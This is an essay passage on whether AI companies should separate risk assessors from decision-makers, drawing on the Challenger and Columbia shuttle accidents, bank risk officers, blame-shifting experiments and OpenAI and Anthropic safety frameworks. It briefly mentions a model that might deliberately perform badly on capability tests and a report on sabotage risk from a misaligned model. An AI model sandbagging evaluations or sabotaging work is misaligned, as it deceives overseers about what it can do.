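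OpenAI chose to be cautious with Astra, slowing development before it knew whether the model was Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards on models that have reached Critical or that the company forecasts will reach it, but it doesn't specify how confident the forecast must be. OpenAI compared the decision with one from June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. Both were sensible judgments about how cautious to be, and OpenAI could not have made them from test results alone.

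Anthropic had made a similar choice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These included stronger protection against theft of the model and measures to stop it from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier plans gave the weapons measures four layers: checks on who was using the model, filters that worked during a conversation, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new ways around the filters. Anthropic activated the safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that required them, though it had not determined that the model had. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model.

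Nine months later, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automated AI research, and acknowledged that the judgment was subjective. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had identified and reduced the most immediate dangers from a misaligned model. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That was a good way to make less depend on an uncertain judgment. Still, Anthropic had applied the stronger safeguards in 2025 because it was in doubt, whereas in 2026 it did not treat doubt as enough to trigger the formal requirement. Readers can't tell from the two judgments alone whether Anthropic had better evidence the second time or demanded less.

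### Who authorised the assessors to choose?

One reason to separate the roles is to keep assessors out of policy. But if their verdicts already contain judgments about what is acceptable, separation can hand policy choices to people with no mandate to make them. For example, a company may pick a specialist in biological weapons because she understands how people make them. When she finds the safeguards sufficient, she also largely decides, without having been asked, how much delay to medical research would be worth a given reduction in the risk of an attack.

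As a result, a worried assessor might demand near certainty and block a model that the executive would reasonably have released, while a more relaxed one might clear a model that she would have stopped if she had seen the high end of the range.

Defenders of value-free advice usually argue that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should choose collective goals, not a handful of experts. That argument applies only partly to a company. Its chief executive has the authority to accept a risk on the company's behalf, but the people outside the company who might die elected neither her nor the assessors. Leaving value judgments to her follows the company's rules, but outsiders can object to those judgments only if she makes them public.

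### Fixing the rule in advance

The decision-maker could settle such choices beforehand in a public rule. At the invented company, it might read: "Compare the high end of the range with 1 in 5,000 a year, and if the tests are inconclusive, treat the model as over the limit." The assessors would then apply a degree of caution that someone with authority had chosen before anyone knew which model it would stop. The 1983 committee wanted its guidelines to settle what it called risk assessment policy in this way. OpenAI's framework contains a small example: if a model might be deliberately performing badly on tests, assessors should find a way around this or use a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

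The ASL-3 decision is good evidence that such a rule can work. Anthropic's policy at the time required staff to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, and the company had already accepted what would follow if they couldn't. Nobody had to prove that Opus 4 was dangerous. But the rule was fairly easy to obey because Anthropic could still release the model. A rule that required Anthropic to cancel the launch would have been a harder test.

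Precise rules have sometimes been impossible to apply. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in scale could take a model over a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin. Its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence, so staff had used observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Staff still had to use judgment despite the number in the policy, but because the number was public, Anthropic had to explain why it had not followed it.

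Publishing a rule early also gives outsiders time to find its ambiguities. After Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, readers noticed that "doubling" the pace of AI progress could mean doubling either the growth in AI's abilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified the wording in April. If nobody had noticed until a model came close to the threshold, the company would have chosen between the two meanings knowing the consequences of each.

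OpenAI's lack of a standard for Critical models shows the problem with leaving a gap in the rule. By August, when Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, the company already knew which product its choice of caution level would affect.

No set of rules will cover every value judgment. In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) suggests an approach for the rest: advisers state the values involved as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out several policies that serve different goals. An AI assessor could write, "This model needs more safeguards if the company will accept only a 5% chance of missing a dangerous model, but not if it will accept a 20% chance." The executive would then choose which chance to accept and sign that decision.

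The decision-maker doesn't need to make every value judgment. In the invented example, the model passes if each end of the range gets less than about 12% of the weight and fails if each gets more. Assessors who are sure the right figure is under 10% can settle the matter themselves. If they can't tell whether it is above or below 12%, they should ask her.

The same test works for judgments too small for any rule to cover, such as whether a half-correct answer about growing a virus counts as dangerous help. Several people can grade the same answers separately and report how often they disagree. If the strictest and most lenient graders would put the model on the same side of the threshold, their differences don't matter much. If they wouldn't, choosing between their grades means deciding how cautious to be, and the assessors should send that choice to the decision-maker with both sets of grades.

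## Does separation protect the assessors' independence?

Separation only partly protects the assessors' independence. If assessment is a separate job, a decision-maker who wants a lower estimate has to get it from someone else, who may refuse. But the decision-maker may have hired that person, set her deadline and paid her in company shares, and may be free to withhold her findings. Before two space shuttle accidents, engineers whose job was to judge the danger could not get their warnings to the people in charge. Studies of banks suggest that having a risk officer matters, and so do the officer's rank and access to the board.

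### Five parts of independence

Nobody can look up whether an assessor is "independent", but outsiders can check the conditions she works under.

| Part | What to check |
|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Can the executive who wants the launch replace the assessor? |
| Budget and timetable | Can that executive cut her staff, computing power or testing days? |
| Pay | Does she earn more if the product launches on time? |
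| Reporting line | Does her finding reach the decision-maker in her own words? |
| Publication | Can anyone outside read a finding that the company dislikes? |

An assessor can have some of these protections without the others. Anthropic cannot dismiss METR's staff, for example, but it could remove parts of their reviews. OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group, although a board committee can ask to see the group's work.

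Pay can bias an assessor without anyone pressuring her, so it is easy to overlook. Suppose an evaluator owns $2 million of her company's shares, and a delayed launch would cut the share price by 10%. An honest warning that delayed the launch would cost her $200,000, even if every executive welcomed it. Her shares also give her a reason to fear a disaster that would ruin the company, but this incentive is weaker than it seems, because she can't lose more than the shares are worth, however many people die, and she can sell them before the disaster happens.

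### The night before the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. Hot gas escaping through a joint could destroy the shuttle. The forecast for launch time on the morning of 28 January 1986 was about 26°F. On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and soot had blown past some of them.

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, reconstructed the events of the evening before the launch. Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against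 the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the engineers' reading of the data and objected to setting a new temperature limit the night before a launch.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of soot from earlier flights. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of it. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers agreed to recommend the launch.

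Lund was both the head of the engineers and a member of management, so he could reverse the engineers' advice by acting as a manager, without anyone dismissing an engineer or altering a chart. He later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried to prove that it wasn't. The engineers couldn't prove that, because Boisjoly had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved in the cold and still had no figure for the added risk. Soot had also blown past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. When the evidence is this thin, whoever decides which side must prove its case largely decides the outcome.

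Hardy also refused to overrule the contractor, Thiokol. He meant this as a safeguard, but it effectively gave Thiokol a veto, so anyone who wanted to launch needed the company to reverse its advice. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed it at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer".

The engineers' objections stopped at Marshall. Stanley Reinartz, its shuttle manager, testified that he had decided not to take them to the next level. Late that night he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Mulloy told him about rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, because he thought the issue had been resolved at his level and no launch rule covered the temperature of the joints. Aldrich testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and two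 other senior officials. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

NASA also had staff whose separate job was safety, but nobody thought to invite one of them to the teleconference. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called this the "silent safety program". Marshall's head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development. At headquarters, the chief engineer had a staff of 20, of whom one spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and maintenance and another spent a tenth. The safety staff missed a trend that Marshall's head of reliability later said "just jumps off the page" once somebody assembles the data. Inspectors had found one problem with these O-rings in the first nine flights, but more than half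 of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth had one.

If the engineers had been more independent, their warning would probably have gone further that night. Independence might not have helped earlier, when they agreed with their managers that the shuttle could keep flying with damaged seals. The chart Boisjoly presented at the teleconference included the reasons for continuing to fly in ordinary weather.

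### Four estimates for the same engines

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman compared estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100, and NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

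He also collected four estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Source of the estimate | Chance per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made a rough calculation of his own. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously some 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Since each engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission:

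- 250,000 ÷ 500 = 500 engine flights
- one new failure in 500 engine flights = a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission

A shuttle had three engines, but some engine failures would be harmless, and the shuttle could abort a mission on two engines. He therefore thought that unknown problems alone made it impossible to estimate the risk to a mission at less than 1 in 500, and known but unsolved problems added to that risk.

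The figures rise as the estimator's stake in the engines falls, as people who favour separation would expect. But these were four opinions, some from informal interviews after an accident, and independence did not guarantee accuracy. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate of the overall risk was far closer than management's. However, the main engines never destroyed a shuttle. If the risk from them had stayed at 2 in 100, the chance of 135 missions without such a loss would have been about 7%. Either NASA's later improvements made the engines much safer or the most independent estimate was probably too high.

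Marshall's engineers reported to the managers whose risk estimate was more than 300 times lower than theirs, yet this had evidently not changed what the engineers believed. An organisation that wants a low official estimate doesn't need to influence its assessors if it can get the estimate from someone else.

### The safety office that NASA built afterwards

After the Challenger disaster, the Rogers commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created an office within months, and in December 1986 it issued an instruction providing for a "separate and independent assessment function". On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off its fuel tank during launch and punctured a wing.

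The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how little independence the new arrangement provided. The head of the safety office set policy but had no direct authority over the safety staff who worked on the shuttle. The shuttle programme paid for those staff, so its budget affected how much safety work it could "buy". Government auditors objected to this in 1990, but NASA did not change it. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, and also ran a prelaunch review in which he was supposed to assess his own activities independently.

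While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers studying the foam strike asked for pictures of the damage. Managers refused, so the team had to prove the danger without images that might have shown it. The team's briefing lasted 40 minutes, but the managers who ran the mission heard a three-minute version. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were largely silent. As with Challenger, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the burden of proof should have been on the managers.

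The board wanted NASA to set up a technical authority that headquarters would fund directly, with "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". Stephen Turcotte, a board member whom Warwick quoted in the aviation press, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would have had much more power than an adviser, because only it could have waived a technical requirement or decided what counted as an anomaly, and it would have verified that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA later drew on this idea when it wrote rules on who must sign off on a risk.

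The Columbia Accident Investigation Board supported its proposal by pointing to organisations that already worked this way. The US Navy's nuclear ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, under technical authorities separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the Air Force, had helped bring the failure rate of those launches down to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the Air Force and commercial companies flew different rockets with different budgets, and the board had picked successful organisations without looking for unsuccessful ones with the same structure.

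### Risk officers at banks

Banks provide larger samples. Traders and executives can earn bonuses from bets that usually pay off but occasionally lose a lot of money, and risk officers are supposed to restrain them. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli examined whether banks with stronger risk officers took fewer such bets. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007.

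They scored each company for each year from 1994 to 2009 on six facts, mostly collected by hand from annual filings. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether that committee met more often than average. They measured "tail risk", the danger of very large losses, by the average fall in the company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, about 12 days a year. The mean was 4.7%.

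Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk in the next. This held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, which rules out permanent differences between companies as the explanation. The simple correlation between the score and the next year's tail risk was not statistically significant, so the result depends on adjusting properly for size and other differences.

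In 1994 only 40% of the companies had a chief risk officer, but by 2008 all of them did, so having a separate post can't explain why some did better than others at the end of the crisis. In 2009 the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of the companies.

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that US banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. Most of the usual measures of good corporate governance, such as board independence, had no such link with performance, and some were linked to worse performance. Another study, *Risk governance*, found that US bank holding companies whose boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk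 to take performed significantly better. That benefit may have come from better decision-makers, without any change in the assessors' independence.

None of these studies can prove that independent risk officers made banks safer, because a cautious bank might both avoid dangerous loans and promote its risk officer. There is some evidence for this, since the companies with the highest tail risk in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions for the next decade. A bank might also become more cautious after a scare and change both its lending and its risk officer's role. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further statistical tests and concluded that such changes could not entirely explain their results, but acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to tell apart.

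The studies also measured losses and returns, not whether independent officers estimated risk more accurately, so they can't separate the effect of honest assessment from the effect of having the power to stop a trade. The results don't transfer easily to AI either. A bank's shareholders lose money when its bets fail, which gives them a reason to want a strong risk officer, but most victims of an AI catastrophe might own no shares in the company.

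### How separation can weaken assessors

The Columbia investigation also supports the opposite worry, that assessors outside an organisation's main work lose touch with it. The board blamed the poor communication about the foam strike mostly on the engineering team's lack of a direct connection to the managers running the mission. It also found that the engineers who analysed the safety of whole systems were separated from NASA's mainstream engineers and had too little influence on design. In meetings, safety staff could either approve other people's analysis or argue against colleagues who nearly always had more information. Evaluators at an AI company could lose touch in the same way if they first see a model after training and know little about how its developers built it.

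Separation also causes delays. The US institute that assessed workplace hazards from a separate department produced many documents that the regulator never used. An independent AI evaluator who finishes a careful study a month after a model's launch can't affect the decision to launch it.

A group that can only advise may also soften its advice so that people keep listening. Suppose a safety group expects its chief executive to accept about two serious objections a year. If it raises ten, she may come to regard its objections as routine. So it drops the ones it is least sure of and changes "do not release" to "release with extra monitoring". The company can then truthfully report that she has always followed the group's advice, and outsiders cannot tell how much the group softened it beforehand. In its framework, OpenAI asks its advisers for recommendations that are as non-disruptive as possible,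 which may encourage this. No one has measured how often this happens at AI companies, and it would be hard to measure because objections that were never raised leave no record.

Giving the assessors a veto would remove that reason for softening their advice but create another, which is pressure from whoever needs their approval. Hardy's refusal to launch without Thiokol's agreement put pressure on Thiokol to give it. A chief executive who can ignore an unwelcome finding has less reason to try to change it.

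These are good arguments against isolating assessors, but much weaker ones against protecting them. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money and lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis. Direct funding would have helped with both problems without keeping them out of the meetings. A developer could likewise let its evaluators follow a model throughout training while someone outside the product team sets their pay and hears their complaints.

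### What AI safety staff have said

Most public evidence from inside AI companies comes from people who have left. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he co-led a team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but *Fortune* reported that it never came close to providing this. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team and said it would integrate the work across its research. That could have given the researchers better access to other projects, but they also lost a leader who could ask for resources on their behalf.

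Pay became an issue the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described the GPT-4 test in India, had left OpenAI without signing an agreement not to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After *Vox* reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so, and it released former employees from their agreements. Until then, an assessor who wanted to warn the public after leaving had to consider the risk of losing her shares.

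Later departures raised the question of what staff could publish. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October 2024, partly to publish more freely. He also wrote that it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that Tom Cunningham, who had studied AI's economic effects as an economist at OpenAI, had told colleagues on leaving that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should address hard subjects but was also an actor in the world, with responsibility for outcomes. A safety evaluator with a result that embarrassed the company could face the same conflict, although Cunningham himself was not assessing catastrophic risks.

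Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in his resignation letter that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter is weak evidence about any particular assessment because he gave no examples and also wanted to pursue poetry.

Not everyone who leaves is critical. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent, wrote in July 2025, shortly after leaving, that more people there worked on safety than outsiders might think, mostly on practical dangers such as self-harm and biological weapons. He added that OpenAI had not published most of this work and should publish more.

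People who resign are not a fair sample of a company's staff. Some join competitors, and those who stay usually have shares and colleagues to consider before speaking. Still, none of these former employees publicly accused an executive of rewriting a risk estimate. They complained about computing power, shares and publication, which a company can control without changing an estimate.

### What a separate role secures by itself

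A separate role gives someone the time and the duty to estimate the risk. It also makes the estimate more likely to be recorded separately from the argument for launching. Investigators could reconstruct Thiokol's reversal partly because its engineers had put their recommendation on a chart and sent it to NASA before the managers took over the decision. If Lund had made both judgments alone, investigators might have had no earlier recommendation to compare with the final advice.

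Giving assessors a separate role does not secure any of the five parts of independence in the table. A chief executive can create a separate safety team and still choose its leader, limit its computing power, pay it in shares, have it report to the head of product and keep its findings private. Moving the assessors to another organisation does more, because the company can no longer dismiss them or pay them in shares. But the company may still control what they see, when they see it and what they publish. Even the European Food Safety Authority, which no company controls, relies on manufacturers for many of its safety studies.

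The reporting line may be the most valuable part to fix first. Before both shuttle accidents, engineers recognised the danger or asked for evidence that might have revealed it, but their concerns did not reach the people who could act on them. The bank study that examined reporting lines also supports this, though its evidence is only correlational. With a direct line to the board, Boisjoly would still have lacked data, but the people deciding whether to launch would have known he lacked it.

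## Does separation leave the decision without an owner?

A decision can still have an owner when risk assessment is separated from it, but the separation gives everyone involved a plausible excuse. A rule that names one final decision-maker removes some of the excuses, but that person is barely accountable unless others can read the assessment she received, see her reasons for departing from it, and act if those reasons are bad.

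### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways, so it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Companies have the same problem.

Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame only the organisation. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers little for it (Thompson, 2014, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*), and people then often stop looking for anyone else at fault. Blaming only the organisation makes its members all equally guilty or all excused, including any who objected.

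Thompson preferred to judge each person separately. In his view, someone is responsible for an outcome if her acts or omissions helped cause it and she didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. The main difficulty is deciding which excuses to accept, and *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) goes through the common ones. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in an organisation, where one official can easily replace another. But if it excuses the first official, it excuses the replacement too, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing nobody else had been ready to do the same thing.

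Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive is responsible for a subordinate's mistake if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because she was rewarding people for finishing quickly, even if she didn't foresee the exact mistake. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options, and they remain responsible for the one they picked.

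Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. It may be impossible to name the person responsible for all the damage from an oil spill, but possible to name the person who skipped a standard precaution while drilling the well. He concedes that after a large disaster, the individuals' combined faults can still seem too small for the harm. He therefore wants organisations to appoint people in advance to watch how decisions are made and fix any flaws in the process, so that someone is also at fault if those flaws aren't fixed.

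The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, deliberately blamed no individual. One of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. In its 567-page report, the commission instead blamed such things as a "failure of imagination". Thompson objects that nobody could tell from this which jobs to redesign.

Some of the trouble comes from the word "responsible", which has several meanings. Suppose a chief executive approves a release after reading a report in which an evaluator faked the results. She is causally responsible for any harm that follows, because her approval helped cause it, but she isn't morally to blame if she had no reason to doubt the report. Legal responsibility may fall on the company alone, as California's fines on developers do. She still has a duty to explain what she relied on and why she went ahead.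 A company that names a decision-maker in its rules mainly assigns this last duty. Its rules can't determine who caused a disaster or who deserves blame for it.

### Experiments on shifting blame

Economists have run laboratory experiments on whether people use others to avoid blame. In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly either chose how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to choose for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents chose, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that the person who hires the agent feels less responsible, and the agent feels he is only carrying out orders.

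In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured who gets punished when one person can hand a decision to another. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points equally, or take 9, give player B 9, and leave 1 each for the other two, the recipients. A could also make B choose between these two splits, and B couldn't refuse. One recipient could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

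When A chose the unfair split himself, recipients took 4.27 points from him on average. When A handed the choice to B and B chose the unfair split, they took only 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Players in A's position seem to have expected this, because they handed over the choice much more often when recipients could punish.

| | Recipients could not punish | Recipients could punish |
|---|---|---|
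| A chose the unfair split | 66% | 17% |
| A handed the choice to B | 17% | 56% |
| A chose the fair split | 17% | 28% |
| Groups that ended with the unfair split | 80% | 39% |

Handing over the choice earned A 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for making the fair choice himself and 4.73 for making the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, A handed over the choice 53% of the time in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five, and recipients did not learn to punish him more for it. Letting a die choose shifted less of the blame than letting a person choose. When the die produced the unfair split, A lost 2.98 points.

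Bartling and Fischbacher suggest measuring responsibility by how much each player's move raised the chance of the unfair split. Based on the choices people actually made, that chance was about 39% at the start and 40% after A handed over the choice, and B then raised it to 100%. On this measure, B bears about 98% of the responsibility. The recipients were harder on A than the measure is, giving A about a quarter of the two players' combined punishment. They had a point, because A could have reduced the chance to zero by choosing the fair split. Similarly, a chief executive who approves a release that everyone expected her to approve hardly changes what people thought would happen, but she could have prevented it.

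*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) studied groups whose members could each doubt that their choice mattered. Its 252 participants, mostly students, could take €10 and have a healthy mouse gassed, or take nothing and save it. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have been gassed otherwise, as participants learned afterwards. Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if one or more members took the money, eight mice died. In these groups 58.6% of participants took it, and every mouse died. Participants who thought their choice was unlikely to matter were more willing to take the money. The same effect appeared when the alternative to taking €10 was a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer.

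Most of those mice would have died under the rule even if people's behaviour hadn't changed. If eight people had each refused the money as often as those who decided alone, all eight would have refused less than 1% of the time. A company in which several offices can each stop a release has the opposite rule, because a single refusal is enough to prevent harm. The mouse groups look more like the AI industry as a whole, where one developer can release what all the others have held back. Each developer can then argue that its restraint would achieve nothing. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses, as saying that the company would have found someone else if he had refused, though he added that this didn't excuse him.

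These games show that people can shift blame and that some will go out of their way to do so, but they can't show how much an executive would. Player A was an anonymous student who stood to gain four points, worth about $10, by being unfair, and who knew exactly what each option would do to the others. A chief executive faces an uncertain risk, has a career to lose, and normally asks her assessors for advice without giving them the decision. The games most closely match the case of an executive who passes the final decision to a delegate, as OpenAI's framework allows. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, also objects that such games measure blameworthy behaviour only indirectly, through unequal divisions of money.

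Who gets blamed also depends on how the decision is set up. In a 2015 experiment, three people voted in turn on a fair or unfair split, and recipients gave the heaviest punishment to the person who cast the deciding vote. *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation* (Kraus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 270 participants, but added a default option and changed how people got their roles. This time the first person to vote for the unfair split lost the most, an average of 2.30 points, compared with 1.82 for the person who cast the deciding vote. An advisory group that is the first to recommend a release might therefore get more blame than it expects.

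Trying to shift blame can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's experiment in *Shifting Blame?*, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision. *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (2025) reports that politicians can reduce the blame for a failing service by pointing out that they delegated it, though this works better in some contexts than in others.

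### One release and four offices

The invented company from the opening section shows how people can have several excuses for a single decision. Its evaluators estimate the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, and possibly as high as 1 in 1,000. Suppose they include this estimate in a 60-page report and note that they ran out of time for one test of the model's knowledge of dangerous viruses.

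An advisory group of senior staff reads the report. The group discusses limiting the model to vetted users, but the product team dislikes the idea and the group drops it. It sends the chief executive two pages in which it calls the residual risk "low" and recommends releasing the model to everyone with extra monitoring. She approves the release that afternoon. The board hears about it a week later, in one paragraph of a longer update. Eight months after that, an attacker uses the model to make a weapon, and 10,000 people die.

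| Office | What it knew | What it could stop | What it can say afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | The whole range and the missing test | Nothing, though they could refuse to call the report finished | "We supplied the numbers." |
| Advisory group | The same, and the plan for vetted users | Nothing formally, but the chief executive had always followed its advice | "We only advise." |
| Chief executive | A "low" risk and a recommendation | The release | "The experts cleared it." |
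| Board | That the release had happened | Continued access to the model | "We were only informed." |

All four statements are more or less true. The attacker deserves most of the blame, but the company still needs to know what its own people did wrong.

The advisers' excuse that they only advise is reasonable in principle. When someone else freely decides whether to take advice, that decision comes between the advice and the harm, and courts sometimes treat such a decision as relieving the adviser of responsibility. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, an unsigned summary of the 1980 article, Thompson accepted this excuse in some cases, depending on how much influence the adviser had. These advisers had a great deal of influence, since their advice had always settled the matter. They also knew about a safer plan and left it out of the two pages, so the chief executive never had the chance to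 reject it. The evaluators have a stronger claim to the excuse because they reported the high estimate and admitted the gap in their tests, although they could have objected when they saw what the summary left out.

The chief executive can honestly say that nobody told her about the 1 in 1,000. Officials who approved the Challenger launch hadn't heard about the engineers' objections either. Thompson's question is whether she should have known that something like this was likely, and she should have. Anyone who runs a large company knows that short summaries tend to leave out doubts, and she could have asked for the range or called in the evaluators. It would also be wrong for her to say "the experts cleared it", because they had no authority to accept the risk. She might add that a rival was about to release a similar model anyway, but the rival's chief executive could say the same about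 her.

The directors learned of the release too late to prevent it. But their ignorance was at least partly their own doing, because they had accepted a procedure under which they would always learn too late. They could have asked to see assessments beforehand, and they had eight months to ask what "low" meant.

Specific failures can be attributed to people, though it would be absurd to hold any one of them responsible for 10,000 deaths. Somebody on the advisory group removed the plan for vetted users from the summary. The chief executive approved the release without asking how uncertain the estimate was, and the board let her report to it afterwards. If nobody had the job of checking the information she received, somebody also failed to create that job.

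### What a named decision-maker adds

Defenders of separation reply, with good reason, that the invented company went wrong because its rules were vague, and that it could have given the two jobs to different people under clear ones. Suppose its rules had stated that only the chief executive can accept the residual risk, and that she has to read the full assessment and sign a statement of her reasons. She could no longer claim that the experts had cleared the model, because the rules would give them no power to clear anything, and the board would know whom to question.

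A separate written assessment would make the chief executive more accountable than if she both assessed the risk and made the decision. A founder who does both can lower the estimate without anyone else seeing the higher figure. If evaluators have already written "possibly 1 in 1,000" and the chief executive goes ahead anyway, anyone who has both the assessment and the record of her decision can see that she did so despite that figure.

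The experiments give this reply some support. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, recipients mostly punished whoever had made the final choice. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants considered a disastrous oil spill in which one company had made the decisions about a faulty rig and another had installed it. They judged the first company more responsible. People seem quite ready to hold a decision-maker responsible when they know who it was.

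Part of the reply needs correcting, though, because nobody can override a bare estimate. "1 in 10,000" is not a recommendation. The chief executive needs something to depart from, such as advice against release or a limit the company set in advance. If the company had promised to keep the high end of the estimated range below a fixed limit, and this model exceeded it, she would plainly be making an exception by releasing it. With no limit and no contrary advice, she can call almost any figure acceptable without seeming to override anyone.

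Naming a decision-maker doesn't prevent excuses either. The European Commission was formally responsible for renewing glyphosate's approval, yet it said the deadline had forced it to act. Whether a named decision-maker has to answer for the decision depends on the circumstances.

If the assessment stays inside the company, only insiders will know that she overrode it, and they would risk their jobs by telling anyone else. A published summary helps only if it includes the inconvenient parts, such as the uncertainty missing from Anthropic's public figure for how much AI had sped up its research. In the invented case, the public would have read in the two-page version that the risk was low. Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, since a full account of a model's skill with viruses could help an attacker. But a company can usually publish the estimate, its range and the advisers'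 recommendation without revealing the test questions.

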